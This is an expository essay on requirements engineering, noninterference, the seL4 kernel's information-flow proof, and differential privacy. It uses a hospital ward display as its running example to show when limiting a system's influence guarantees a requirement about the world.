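# Which Requirements About Consequences Can Be Met by Limiting a System's Influence

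## Requirements about the world and properties of a system

People who commission a computer system usually want something to be true outside it. For example, a hospital wants its patients' secrets kept, and a zoo wants every visitor to pay. The engineers who build the system control only what it does at its own inputs and outputs. Several fields study this gap, chiefly requirements engineering, computer security and the study of privacy in statistics. A few requirements can be met just by limiting how much one input may change the system's outputs, no matter who is in the world or what they do. For many others no such limit is enough, and it is not obvious at first which requirements can be met this way.

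Take a computer that drives the display on a hospital ward. The display draws on the patients' open charts (name, bed, pulse, next dose). The same machine also stores sealed records, such as psychiatric histories, which the ward staff have no right to see. The hospital makes two demands:

- The ward display reveals nothing about the sealed records.
- No patient is harmed.

Both are world-level requirements, meaning they concern what happens outside the system. But a tester can examine the secrecy requirement using only the machine, without knowing anything about the ward. She loads one set of sealed records, enters a morning's chart entries and saves everything that appears on the screen. Then she swaps in different sealed records, keeps everything else the same, and runs the morning again. If the screens differ anywhere, information from the sealed records reached the screen. If they would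 match for every pair of sealed records and every possible morning's entries, the display does not depend on the sealed records.

No such test exists for the requirement about harm. As Ammann (1994) writes in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, "software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe." If the display shows a dose of 10 mg, whether that hurts anyone depends on what is in the drug cupboard, on the patient's kidneys and on how tired the nurse is. Two wards could run identical machines with identical outputs, and a patient could die in only one of them.

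The tester checked a system property on her bench. A system property depends only on the system's own behaviour at its inputs and outputs, whatever surrounds it. The environment is everything that receives those outputs and acts on them, including people and other software, along with the information they already have.

### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

Michael Jackson, a software consultant, and Pamela Zave of AT&T Bell Laboratories worked out in the 1990s how a demand on the environment relates to a property of the machine. Zave, in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, her own account of the collaboration, describes the environment as "the only thing" that matters when it comes to requirements. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separated three kinds of statement. A requirement R is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment. A domain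 assumption E describes how the environment behaves regardless of the machine. A specification S is a condition on the events and states that machine and environment share, such as a key press or a signal to a motor. The engineer has succeeded when R follows from the other two:

E, S ⊢ R

In words: put a machine that meets S into a world where E holds, and R will hold there too.

Jackson gives the example of a lift whose passengers want the car to stop level with the floor. The machine has no direct access to the car's position, but it can switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. The environment determines how the motor and sensor relate to the car's position. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off. So the specification can require the machine to cut the motor when the sensor comes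 on, and the car will stop a quarter of an inch short of the floor. If the brake wears until the car coasts for 14 inches, the car will stop almost six inches too high, even though the software still meets its specification.

The demand about harm on the ward has the same form, but its E is much longer because it has to cover pumps, pharmacies, nurses and bodies. Jackson also explained why E tends to be the weak part of the argument. Manufacturers have built computers so carefully that the programming manual is, for practical purposes, true of them. Nobody has made a hospital ward match its description in this way, and any general statement about a ward may have an unlimited number of exceptions. An argument from E and S to R can fail wherever one of those exceptions occurs.

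There are requirements that no machine can guarantee. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through the software for a zoo turnstile. The zoo wanted nobody to enter without paying and everyone who had paid to be able to enter. The machine can enforce payment by locking the barrier, assuming nobody can push a locked barrier. It cannot ensure that everyone who has paid can enter, because a crowd at the gate, a police cordon, or a visitor's own unwillingness to push may prevent it. Jackson and Zave therefore replaced the second requirement with a weaker one, that the machine will not prevent entry, which covers only the machine's part in the outcome the zoo wanted. This weaker requirement can become a specification, which by their rules may mention only events that the machine shares with the environment, may constrain only events that the machine controls,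 and may not depend on the future.

The lift and turnstile examples depend substantially on the domain assumptions E, but the secrecy requirement on the ward needs almost none. Let S be "the screen is the same whatever the sealed records contain", and let R be "the sealed records make no difference to what anyone learns from the display". S guarantees R however honest, curious or clever the staff are, given the modest assumption that the tester has observed everything the display gives out, including, say, how long it takes to refresh. A system property that guarantees a world-level requirement with very weak domain assumptions or none is a surrogate for that requirement.

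Many useful specifications are not surrogates in this sense. Ammann gives the example of a nuclear reactor whose software must issue a shutdown command within a set interval after a sensor reading passes a critical threshold. This is a good system property, but it protects the reactor only if the sensor is accurate and the shutdown equipment works.

### Influence and association

R above is worded carefully because "reveals nothing" can mean two things, and the ward display may satisfy one but not the other.

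If a neighbour's car is in the drive, the neighbour is probably at home. The car and the neighbour's presence are associated, which means that seeing one is evidence about the other, whether or not either causes the other. Influence is how much one thing changes when somebody deliberately changes another and holds everything else fixed. The car has no influence on where the neighbour is, because towing it away would not make the neighbour go out.

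Now suppose that a patient's open chart lists lithium, a common treatment for bipolar disorder. A nurse who reads the display can make a good guess at what the sealed psychiatric history contains, so the display is associated with that history. But the history has no influence on the display, because swapping it for another would leave the display unchanged.

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, showed the same difference in a small program that counts positive results in a health survey of three people. If you pause the program with a debugger and see that the third entry in its database is negative, you learn that the third participant reported a negative result, because the entry is associated with the report. If you then overwrite the entry with "positive", you measure the entry's influence on the count, which will probably go up (the program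 adds some random noise to it). You learn nothing new about the participant, whose report has not changed.

Tschantz and colleagues concluded that an analyst can find an influence by examining only the system, but to find an association she must also know how the inputs are distributed in the population. If the ward computer is moved to a clinic where every patient takes lithium, the drug on the screen no longer reveals anything about an individual patient. The association has vanished although the computer has not changed, and the influence is zero both before and after the move. So a limit on influence (an influence bound) can be a system property, but a limit on association in general cannot.

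The analyst also has to change only the input that represents an attribute, leaving the person's real attribute as it is. Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018) distinguish the two in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*. They point out that if someone could change a person's race, the person would probably end up with a different spouse, address and job as well, and the comparison would no longer be about the system. On the ward, a different psychiatric history in real life would have meant different drugs on the open chart, but changing the history in the sealed file leaves the open chart the same.

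Researchers can measure how an input influences a system's output even when they do not own the system. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) describes how Saikat Guha's group studied Google's advertising. The group posed as one user profile twice and as a second profile once. The two identical visits showed how much the advertisements vary when the profile stays the same. If the second profile's advertisements differed by more than that, the group attributed the excess to the change in profile. It found that a gay man's profile drew many more advertisements for nursing schools, a link nobody would have guessed from reading the advertisements.

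Tschantz and colleagues proved that no method of detecting information flows can be sound when the analyst has no access to the program and little control over its inputs, so they turned to statistics. The bench test on the ward computer has a similar limit. One pair of differing screens refutes the claim that the sealed records have no influence, but even a thousand matching pairs do not prove it. Proving it requires reasoning about the program itself.

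### Properties of one run and properties of two

A system can reveal a secret even if it never displays anything on a list of forbidden items. Suppose the rule is that the display never shows a psychiatric diagnosis, and a programmer obeys it by leaving the line blank when the sealed record contains a diagnosis and printing "none" when it does not. No run of this program breaks the rule, but anyone who compares a blank screen with one that reads "none" can tell which patient has a diagnosis. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, warn of the same problem in databases that refuse dangerous questions, since a refusal can itself disclose information.

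*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) makes the distinction exact by treating a system as the set of all its possible runs. Some rules apply to each run separately, such as the paper's example that the system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A single run that does so is enough to show that the system breaks the rule. Other rules compare runs, so whether one run is acceptable depends on which others the system can produce. Noninterference is a rule of this second kind. It requires that changing a secret input never changes what an observer sees, which is an influence bound of zero.

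The difference matters when software is built in stages. Programmers often begin with a loose design that permits several behaviours and then narrow it down. Narrowing can't break a rule about single runs, because every remaining run was already acceptable, but it can break a rule that compares runs. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system may output 0, 1, or the value of a secret bit, and the design doesn't specify which. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the design satisfies the rule that they must not depend on the secret. If a programmer then narrows the design to "always output the secret bit", the program breaks that rule, even though the programmer has only removed options.

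### What the environment does with an output

If the screen does not change, nobody learns anything from the sealed records. This follows from a property of post-processing, which is anything the environment does with an output without further access to the protected input. If the output is the same in two cases, everything anyone computes from it is the same too.

Suppose the tester runs the ward computer once with a long psychiatric history in the sealed file and once with a blank file, and the screen shows "4 doses due" both times. A nurse who prepares one syringe per dose prepares four in each case, and a pharmacist who always sends one spare sends five. The same is true when chance is involved. If the nurse gets any one syringe wrong with probability 1 in 100, independently of the others, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, whether or not the history is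 in the file. However ingenious or malicious the staff are, nothing they do with the number 4 can make the outcome depend on which file was used.

The argument also holds when the influence is small but not zero. Suppose changing the sealed file can multiply the probability of any given screen by at most 1.1. The probability of a syringe error is the sum, over all possible screens, of the screen's probability times the chance of an error given that screen. Each term can grow by at most a factor of 1.1, so the total can too, and 3.9% can become at most about 4.3%. Gaboardi's lecture slides, *Differential Privacy*, list this "resilience to post-processing" among the basic properties of differential privacy, an influence bound for published statistics. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, extended it to consequences in the world, since if no output becomes much more likely,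 no consequence of an output does either.

### Relative and absolute requirements

The nurse's chance of a syringe error is 3.9% in both runs. This meets a hospital's requirement that the contents of a sealed file make no difference to a patient's risk, at least as far as the display is concerned, but it doesn't meet a requirement that there be no syringe errors.

A relative requirement demands that an outcome be no more likely, or hardly more likely, than in a given comparison case, called the baseline. The secrecy requirement on the ward is relative, though its wording leaves out the baseline, which is a different sealed record or a blank one. An absolute requirement, such as "No patient is harmed", has no baseline and demands that the outcome not happen, or that its probability stay below a fixed figure.

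Dwork illustrated the difference with a smoker named Mary. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums go up. The study has harmed her, so it fails the absolute requirement that it should harm nobody who takes part. But her premiums would have gone up in the same way had she stayed out of it, because the finding did the damage and her own record had next to nothing to do with the finding. Against the baseline "Mary's record was left out", she is no worse off. (She may also be better off, Dwork adds, if the news gets her to give up smoking.)

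Whether the bench test can show that a relative requirement is met depends on the requirement's baseline. A hospital could also reasonably require that no patient be more likely to come to harm than if the display were switched off. With the display off, the nurse works from paper or memory and may make more mistakes or fewer. The bench test shows that the screen stays the same when sealed records are swapped, but not whether the nurse would make more mistakes without the display.

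## How a secure operating-system kernel is proved not to leak

Proving that the sealed records have no influence on the ward display requires reasoning about the computer's software, including the operating-system kernel, which divides memory and processor time among the other programs. If the kernel leaks data between programs, even a carefully written display program isn't enough. In 2013 a team in Sydney proved that a working kernel, seL4, prevents such leaks under stated assumptions. The property they proved is derived from a definition published in 1982.

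### Deleting the secret user's commands

In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Goguen and Meseguer treat a computer as a state machine. It starts in a fixed state, and each command moves it to a new state that depends only on the old state, the command and the user who gave it. In every state, each user sees some output, such as a screen. Goguen and Meseguer assume that this output includes everything the system gives that user.

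A history, w, is a list of who gave which command, in order. To find out whether a secret user interferes with a public user:

1. Take any history w.
2. Delete every command that the secret user gave and leave the rest in order. Call the shorter list purge(w).
3. Run the machine from its starting state on each list, and compare what the public user sees at the end.

The secret user does not interfere if the two views match for every possible history:

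view(w) = view(purge(w))

Suppose a psychiatrist opens a sealed file, a nurse enters a pulse of 72, the psychiatrist adds a diagnosis, and the nurse asks for the bed list. The purged history leaves out the psychiatrist's actions and keeps only the pulse entry and the request for the bed list. The nurse must see the same screen after the purged history as after the full one.

Goguen and Meseguer's example is a file that the secret user can create, change or delete. If the file did not exist at the start, the machine must always report to the public user that it does not exist, even right after the secret user has created it. So the definition requires the machine to hide both what the secret user did and whether he did anything.

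The bench test on the ward computer swapped one secret for another instead of deleting it, but the two methods are equivalent. If two histories differ only in the secret user's commands, deleting those commands turns both into the same list. The public user sees the same thing after either history as she would after that list, so she sees the same thing after both.

The definition works for programs too. Here is one that reads from a secret channel H and a public channel L:

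    input x from H
    input y from L
    output x + y to H
    output y to L

A public user who types 5 gets 5 back, whether x is 0 or 1,000. The secret user can work out the public input, but the definition only forbids influence in the other direction.

Clark and Hunt (2008), in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, give a program that leaks through a branch. In outline:

    read the secret number s
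    if s is 0, read one public digit and discard it
    read the next public digit
    show that digit to the public user

Suppose the public user types 0 and then 1. If s is 0, the program discards the 0 and shows her the 1. Otherwise, it shows her the 0. She can therefore tell from the digit whether s was 0, even though no line of the program copies s to the public channel and she sees only a digit she typed herself.

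### Noninterference and causal effect

Tschantz and colleagues proved that noninterference is equivalent to zero influence, in the sense of influence used in scientific experiments. Their machine can behave randomly, so each sequence of inputs gives a probability distribution over outputs. Probabilistic noninterference requires that any two input sequences with the same public inputs produce the same distribution of public outputs.

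For the meaning of "effect" they turned to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In his models each variable has an equation that computes it from other variables. To intervene on a variable X, you cross out its equation, write X := x instead, and leave every other equation alone. X has an effect on Y, with Z held at z, if there are two values x₁ and x₂ for which

distribution of Y when X := x₁ and Z := z  ≠  distribution of Y when X := x₂ and Z := z

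Tschantz and colleagues proved that a system has probabilistic interference exactly when the secret inputs X have an effect on the public outputs Y for some fixed sequence of public inputs Z. Their proof treats every input and output at each moment as a variable and takes the equations from the system's behaviour, so setting the variable for a secret input means giving the system a different secret. In Clark and Hunt's branching program, with the public inputs held at 0 and 1, setting s to 0 gives an output of 1 and setting s to 7 gives an output of 0, so s has an effect.

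Noninterference concerns what an output depends on. The definition compares outputs with one another, not with a list of good or bad outcomes. A program that answers 4 to every question satisfies it, even when 4 is the wrong answer.

### The proof for seL4

The simplest way to keep the sealed records away from the display would be to put the two on separate computers with no cable between them. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) proposed a "separation kernel" that recreates this arrangement on a single processor, closely enough that programs cannot detect that they share a machine. seL4 is a general-purpose microkernel, which provides only the few services that all other software needs, but it can serve as a separation kernel. When the machine starts, an initial program divides it into partitions, sets up any one-way channels between them, and then removes itself.

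Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel enforces this separation. Their proof, checked by a program called Isabelle/HOL, applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. The proof assumes that all the software in the partitions is malicious and works together, and that the attacker knows everything about the system except the contents of other partitions. The closest earlier work, on a commercial kernel called INTEGRITY-178B, applied to a hand-written model that people had matched to the code by informal argument.

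The proof establishes nonleakage, a property related to Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference. Nonleakage requires that the contents of one partition not influence another unless the configuration permits a flow between them. It does not require the kernel to hide whether a partition did anything. The partitions take turns on a fixed timetable, so code in each one can calculate how many turns the others have had.

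An earlier project had spent about 25 person-years proving that the C code can do only what a shorter, more abstract specification allows. Murray and colleagues wanted to prove nonleakage for the specification and carry the result over to the code, instead of reasoning about the code directly. This can fail when the specification leaves choices to the programmer, as Clarkson and Schneider's example of the secret bit showed. So Murray and colleagues chose a version of nonleakage that rules out any such choice whose result a user program could see. The existing specification contained several of these choices, and removing them took about 23 person-months.

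The proof reduces a claim about whole histories to a claim about single steps. If two states of the machine look the same to a partition P and to the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which partition runs, they must still look the same to P after one step. When the running partition is allowed to send information to P, this requirement covers only pairs of states in which that partition's contents are also the same. If every possible step meets the requirement, information can reach P only along permitted routes, however long the history.

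When the running partition may not send anything to P, the test is easy to pass. An earlier theorem about seL4 had established that a program can change only what it has authority to change, so the step leaves P as it was. (The same theorem helps to contain faults.)

Most of the team's work was on the steps where information is allowed to flow. They had to show that the kernel, when acting for the running partition, uses only information that partition is allowed to have. One-way messages were among the hardest cases. The kernel must read the state of the receiving mailbox to deliver a message, so the team had to prove that the sender sees the same result whatever that state is. They also had to check that no information remains in the processor's registers, or in a page of memory that all programs share, between one partition's turn and the next. The information-flow project took 51 person-months.

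Trying to prove the property also exposed channels, including one that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. A program in seL4 can use an object, such as a mailbox, only if it holds a capability for it, which is an unforgeable token. When someone deletes the last capability for an object, the kernel deletes the object as well. A partition could therefore find out whether another partition still held a capability for a shared object by deleting its own. The fix was to have the initial program put a spare copy of every shared capability in a store that no partition can open, so no partition ever holds the last one.

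This remedy became one of the proof's assumptions. The full list is long:

- The initial program has set up the partitions, the channels and the spare capabilities correctly.
- The partitions take turns of fixed length in a fixed order, and the timer is the only device that can interrupt the processor. Programs that use other devices must keep checking them.
- The hardware behaves as the team's model describes. No device can write to memory without going through the processor, and partitions cannot reach each other through outside equipment.
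- The compiler, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code are correct.

The proof also applies only to a machine with one processor core. Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2023) explain in *Event-based Compositional Reasoning of Information-Flow Security for Concurrent Systems* that the seL4 team could treat a whole system call as one step because nothing interrupts the kernel while it works. On a multicore machine, several cores can run the kernel's code at once, using the same memory. Zhao and colleagues developed a method for this case and used it on a specification of a multicore kernel.

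Later work has removed some of the assumptions. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a tool that sets up the partitions automatically and a proof that the kernel's binary code, which the processor runs, matches the C code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group's own site, nobody now has to trust the compiler if it uses moderate optimisation settings. The first proofs were for 32-bit Arm processors. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* also lists a confidentiality proof for 64-bit RISC-V, and the company Proofcraft had completed one for 64-bit Arm by mid-2026, according to the announcement *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

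The kernel also keeps changing. The March 2026 release of seL4 (2026) lets software change the partitions' schedule while the system is running. A partition with that power could signal to all the others by changing the length of their turns, so whoever sets up the system has to withhold that power from partitions.

### Timing channels

A covert channel passes information through something that nobody intended for communication. Murray and colleagues' proof rules out covert storage channels, in which one program leaves a trace in memory or a register that another can read, as long as the model includes that location. The proof does not rule out timing channels, in which a program affects how long something takes.

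Murray and colleagues describe a timing channel in seL4. The kernel usually finishes a system call before it switches partitions, so a partition that makes a call at the last moment can overrun its turn. Suppose two partitions alternate turns of 10 milliseconds, and one holds a secret key. The partition with the key overruns to signal a 1 and stops on time to signal a 0. If the other partition can measure the delay, it receives one bit every 20 milliseconds, or 50 bits a second, and can read a 256-bit key in just over five seconds.

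Information can also leak through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When the secret partition reads from memory, it can push the other partition's data out of the cache. The other partition then times its own reads to find which have become slow, so the delays carry information even though every value it reads is correct.

The programming manual that Jackson considered practically true of a computer explains what each instruction computes, but usually gives much less information about how long it takes when other programs have been using the same cache. The model behind the seL4 proof has a similar gap. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) describes the verification as having "no concept of time".

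Before the information-flow proof, Klein, Murray and others on the team wrote in *Provable Security* that they did not expect to prove the absence of timing channels soon. A later project set out to prevent these channels before proving their absence. *Time Protection* (2018) argues that an operating system should prevent leaks through timing as it already prevents leaks through memory, and presents a version of seL4 that does so. For example, a kernel can clear the cache whenever it switches partitions, or give each partition its own share. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* argues that a proof is feasible if the hardware meets a contract with the operating system. In Jackson's terms, this contract is a longer manual. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) sets out a plan to build such a proof on the existing information-flow proofs. The proof was still under way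 in June 2026, when Sison gave a talk on the remaining obstacles, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*.

Trustworthy Systems states that the assumption about hardware is false, because real processors have channels that the model leaves out. The theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model. The group writes that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute".

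### What the proof gives a user

Suppose the hospital puts the ward display in one partition and the sealed records in another, with no channel between them. If the assumptions hold, the contents of the records will not affect what appears on the screen, except perhaps when it appears. This is true whatever software the hospital loads into the display partition, even software written by an enemy, and whoever reads the screen. Nobody needs to inspect that software or know anything about the people on the ward.

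This saves a great deal of work. *Provable Security*, by Klein and others, describes a network router built on seL4. The router can contain a million lines of older code, but its security depends only on the kernel and fewer than 1,500 other lines.

However, Goguen and Meseguer excluded from the guarantee what users learn outside the system and what they infer from information they are allowed to see. A nurse may find a printout of the psychiatric history, or guess the diagnosis from the lithium listed on the open chart. They also left out checking who a user is, so a thief with the psychiatrist's password has the psychiatrist's access.

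The proof also doesn't make a permitted channel safe. Rushby discusses a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. Its encryption unit sits between a component that receives the plain messages and one that sends the encrypted ones. The two components also have to exchange addresses and similar details unencrypted, which requires a bypass around the encryption unit. A separation kernel can ensure that the encryption unit and the bypass are the only routes between them, but it can't prevent the first component from sending a plain message through the bypass. Rushby's design therefore puts a "censor" program there to check that the traffic looks legitimate. The censor reduces the leak to an acceptable rate but doesn't stop it entirely, so the limit on the leak is above zero, like the limits that protect published statistics.

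The proof does not guarantee that the display's output is true or harmless. If a bug makes the screen show 100 mg where the chart has 10 mg, regardless of what the sealed records contain, the kernel leaks nothing about them, but the nurse may still give ten times the charted dose.

### Connected systems and users who react

It took some work to establish that noninterference holds whatever surrounds a system. Goguen and Meseguer's machines are deterministic, so the same commands always produce the same outputs. Many real systems are not, and in the 1980s researchers looked for a definition that would cover them. One candidate, deducibility security, required that nothing a public user sees let her rule out any sequence of secret inputs. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, objected that this is a theory of information sharing, which is closer to association than to influence.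 Deducibility security also failed in two environments where a secure system should stay secure.

McCullough found that two systems could each satisfy the definition and still leak when connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which he co-wrote, gives his example. Machine A receives secret messages and sends some of its own, at times nobody can predict. At some point it publicly outputs "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" to describe the total number of secret messages it has received and sent. On its own A is secure, because "odd" could mean none received and one sent, one received and none sent, or two received and one sent. Machine B is the same except that it waits for "stop" to arrive from outside.

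Now suppose the two machines are connected, so that each machine's secret messages go to the other and A's "stop" goes to B. Every message between them adds one to both counts. If five messages pass between them and nothing else happens, both machines output "odd". If somebody outside also sends A one secret message, A has counted six and outputs "even", while B still outputs "odd". Whenever the two answers differ, a public observer knows that a secret message came in from outside.

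B shows the weakness, because a secret message that arrives just before "stop" flips B's answer, and B has no time to send another message to hide the change. McCullough's replacement, restrictiveness, forbids a secret input from changing anything that affects later public behaviour, so the machine must respond to "stop" in the same way whether or not a secret message has just arrived. Restrictive machines remain restrictive when connected. For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer considered, restrictiveness and noninterference are the same property.

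Secure systems can become insecure when they are connected in a feedback loop. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives connection when no information loops back, and gave a method for connecting systems safely when it does. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, showed that two programs can each satisfy the condition that several widely known security tools enforce and still be insecure when they run side by side.

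A loop can also run through the environment. In an example from Tschantz and colleagues, Google passes a user's secret input to an advertiser, who responds by changing what he sends back, and this changes the advertisements the user sees. The input may not interfere with the advertisements when Google is analyzed alone, but it does when the advertiser is included. Post-processing is harmless only when whoever does it has no other access to the secret, and here the advertiser receives the secret from Google. The seL4 proof assumes that partitions cannot communicate through outside equipment, which rules out such loops.

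Wittbold and Johnson found the other failure, which needs only one system and a user who pays attention. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, turned their example into a short program that repeats these steps:

    choose x to be 0 or 1, unpredictably
    output x to H
    input y from H
    output x XOR y to L

XOR gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. A public user who sees a 1 learns nothing about y, because x could have been either bit. But the secret user sees x before he chooses y. He can make the public output 1 by entering the opposite of x, or 0 by entering x itself, so he can send any message without error, one bit at a time.

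If x is a fair coin toss, this program even passes the probabilistic test in Tschantz and colleagues' theorem, because the public output is a fair coin toss whether y is fixed at 0 or at 1. The user's way of choosing inputs affects the output even though the input itself does not. Wittbold and Johnson therefore proposed protecting the user's strategy, the rule for picking each input based on what he has seen so far. O'Neill and colleagues' definition requires that replacing one secret strategy with another never changes what a public user could see.

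A user can leak a secret without meaning to. Clark and Hunt retell David Sands's example of a website that takes Alice's credit card number and offers her a discount code, which is the card number encrypted. When she later enters the code, the site decrypts it and sends the number to Bob. The site passes the older test because the output Bob receives is consistent with every possible sequence of inputs from Alice, yet she has leaked her card number by using the site as intended.

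Clark and Hunt also proved that deterministic programs, which make no unpredictable choices, do not have this problem. The secret user can predict everything such a program will show him, so reacting to it gains him nothing over writing his list of inputs beforehand. Testing fixed lists of inputs is therefore enough. The seL4 proof also covers reactive programs in another way, because it compares machines whose secret partitions may differ in their entire contents, including the program that runs there and so whatever strategy it follows.

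## Privacy in published statistics

A separation kernel can keep the sealed records from influencing the ward display at all, because the display doesn't need them. A statistical office, however, has to let the records it collects influence the tables it publishes, because tables that stayed the same whatever people answered would contain no information about the population. The office must still protect each person who supplied a record.

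In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. This requirement is world-level because it concerns what people come to know, and it is probably close to what most respondents expect. However, Dwork's *Differential Privacy* (2006) includes a proof, joint work with Moni Naor, that no useful database can meet it in general.

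### Why no useful database can meet Dalenius's goal

Suppose people regard their exact height as private, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Somebody knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. He can infer little about her height from this alone, but if he looks up the Lithuanian average and finds that it is 66 inches, he knows that she is 64 inches tall. He could not have worked this out without the database, so the database fails Dalenius's test.

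This can happen even if Terry Gross is not in the database. In that case, her data has no influence on the Lithuanian average, and the office has no record of hers to delete or disguise.

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, extended the example to almost any secret and any useful release. They showed how to construct a piece of side information that is worthless alone but exposes the secret once the office publishes. In a small case it works like this:

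1. Take some questions that the release will answer and that nobody can answer beforehand. Say there are four yes/no questions, and the answers will be 1011.
2. Take a secret about somebody, also written as four bits, such as 0110.
3. Combine the two with XOR, bit by bit, which gives 1101. Write this on a note and hand it to the attacker.

If all 16 possible sets of answers are equally likely, the note is useless before publication, because each of the 16 possible secrets fits it equally well. After publication, the attacker combines the note, 1101, with the published answers, 1011, and recovers the secret, 0110. The published answers are both the useful output and the key to the secret, so the note can just as well hide a secret about a person who never took part.

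Real survey answers are less random than coin tosses, and an analyst can often guess some of them. Dwork and Naor therefore measure how hard it is to guess the whole list of answers on the first attempt. If the best guess has a 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) chance of being right, the list has 10 bits of "min-entropy". A standard tool, the randomness extractor, can condense a long, partly predictable list into a shorter key that is almost perfectly random. Dwork and Naor require at least 3ℓ bits of min-entropy, plus a small margin, to hide a secret of ℓ bits.

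Adding noise to the answers doesn't stop the attack either. The person writing the note can't know which noisy answers the attacker will see, so Dwork and Naor use a "fuzzy" extractor, which produces the same key from any two lists that agree in most places. The attacker can therefore rebuild the key from any noisy answers accurate enough to be useful.

Someone with both the note and the release exposes a secret more often than someone with only the note. The difference between their chances of success is at least

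1 − (a + b + c + 2^−ℓ)

where a is the chance that the data contain no secret of the right length, b is the best chance of exposing one from the release without any note, and c measures how far the key is from perfectly random. If a, b and c are each 1% and the secret has 10 bits, the gap is about 97 percentage points.

Dalenius's goal sets no limit on what an attacker may already know, so a single contrived case is enough to refute it. The refutation therefore holds even though whoever writes the note must already know the secret and could simply tell the attacker. Dwork and Naor concede that their attacker is "arguably contrived", but the height example is less artificial, because people often know how someone compares with an average without knowing the average. Dwork and Naor identify usefulness itself as the obstacle, since the proof covers every release except useless ones, such as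 a blank page or random digits.

Encryption achieves something very like Dalenius's goal for secret messages. An eavesdropper who intercepts a well-encrypted message learns nothing about its contents that he could not have learned without it. The message is still useful to the recipient, who has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. With published statistics, a key cannot separate the reader from the attacker, because they may be the same person.

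Dalenius's goal is a limit on association, so no inspection of the office's software can show whether a release meets it.

### Differential privacy

Dwork concluded from the case of Terry Gross that, because a release can expose someone who isn't in the data, an office cannot promise to prevent every exposure, but it can promise that taking part adds little to the risk. Dwork describes this as a move from absolute guarantees to relative ones. Dalenius's goal also involved a comparison, with a world in which the reader has no access to the database, but a useful release has to tell the reader more than they would know in that world. Dwork instead compares the release with one that leaves out a single person's record.

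With Frank McSherry, she turned this into a definition. Let K be the program that produces the statistics, with some randomness in it. Let D₁ and D₂ be any two databases that differ in at most one person's record, and let S be any set of possible outputs. Then K has ε-differential privacy if

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

The office chooses ε (epsilon), a number that is zero or more. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing one person's record can make any output at most about 10.5% more likely. The condition also applies with D₁ and D₂ swapped, so it limits how much less likely an output can become.

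At ε = 0, the definition is the same as noninterference. The statistics would then be worthless, because the output probabilities would be the same for every database. Changing one record at a time can turn any database into any other, and none of those changes would affect the probabilities.

When ε is above zero, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of a given output by up to e^ε, and changing the records of c people can multiply it by up to e^(cε). With ε = 0.01, the limit is 1.01 for one person, 2.7 for a hundred people and about 22,000 for a thousand. A release can therefore be informative about a population while depending very little on any one member. Dwork expected the protection to weaken for larger groups, since the statistics are meant to provide information about large groups.

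The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise. Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes, and the true count is 101 with a certain patient's record and 100 without it. The program picks a number x to publish, with a probability proportional to

e^(−ε × |x − true count|)

so numbers near the truth are the likeliest. Whatever x is, its distances from 100 and from 101 differ by at most 1. The two probabilities therefore differ by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

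With ε = 0.1, the noise averages 10 in size and exceeds 30 about 5% of the time. This matters a lot in a count of 100 diabetic patients at a clinic, but little in a national count of several million. The amount of noise depends on how much one person can change the answer, not on how many people are in the database. A table that sorts people into a thousand categories needs no more noise in each cell than a single count does, because adding one person changes only one cell. But if the office publishes several tables that each include the same person, their factors multiply and their epsilons add, so two tables at ε = 0.1 have a combined limit of ε = 0.2.

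### What taking part can cost

A respondent cares less about the probability of a table than about what happens to her because of it. Let u be any measure of what happens later that is never negative, such as the money she pays an insurer or the number of days she spends in hospital. Write E[u | o] for the average value of u when the office publishes output o. As long as people have no other access to her record, whatever they do with o is post-processing, so E[u | o] is the same whether or not she took part. Her record can only affect how likely each output is. So

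E[u if she takes part] = Σ Pr[K(D₁) = o] × E[u | o]

≤ Σ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) = o] × E[u | o]

= e^ε × E[u if she stays out]

where the sums run over all possible outputs. Swapping D₁ and D₂ gives the matching lower limit, so taking part changes the expected value of u by a factor between e^−ε and e^ε. The calculation is the same as the one for syringe errors on the ward, with an arbitrary quantity in place of the error. It holds for every such quantity at once, and nobody has to list the consequences in advance.

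The restriction to quantities that are never negative is necessary. Suppose a bettor is equally likely to win or lose $100, so the bet's expected value is zero. If the chance of winning rises to 54%, the expected value becomes $8, which is not a multiple of zero. The remedy is to bound gains and losses separately.

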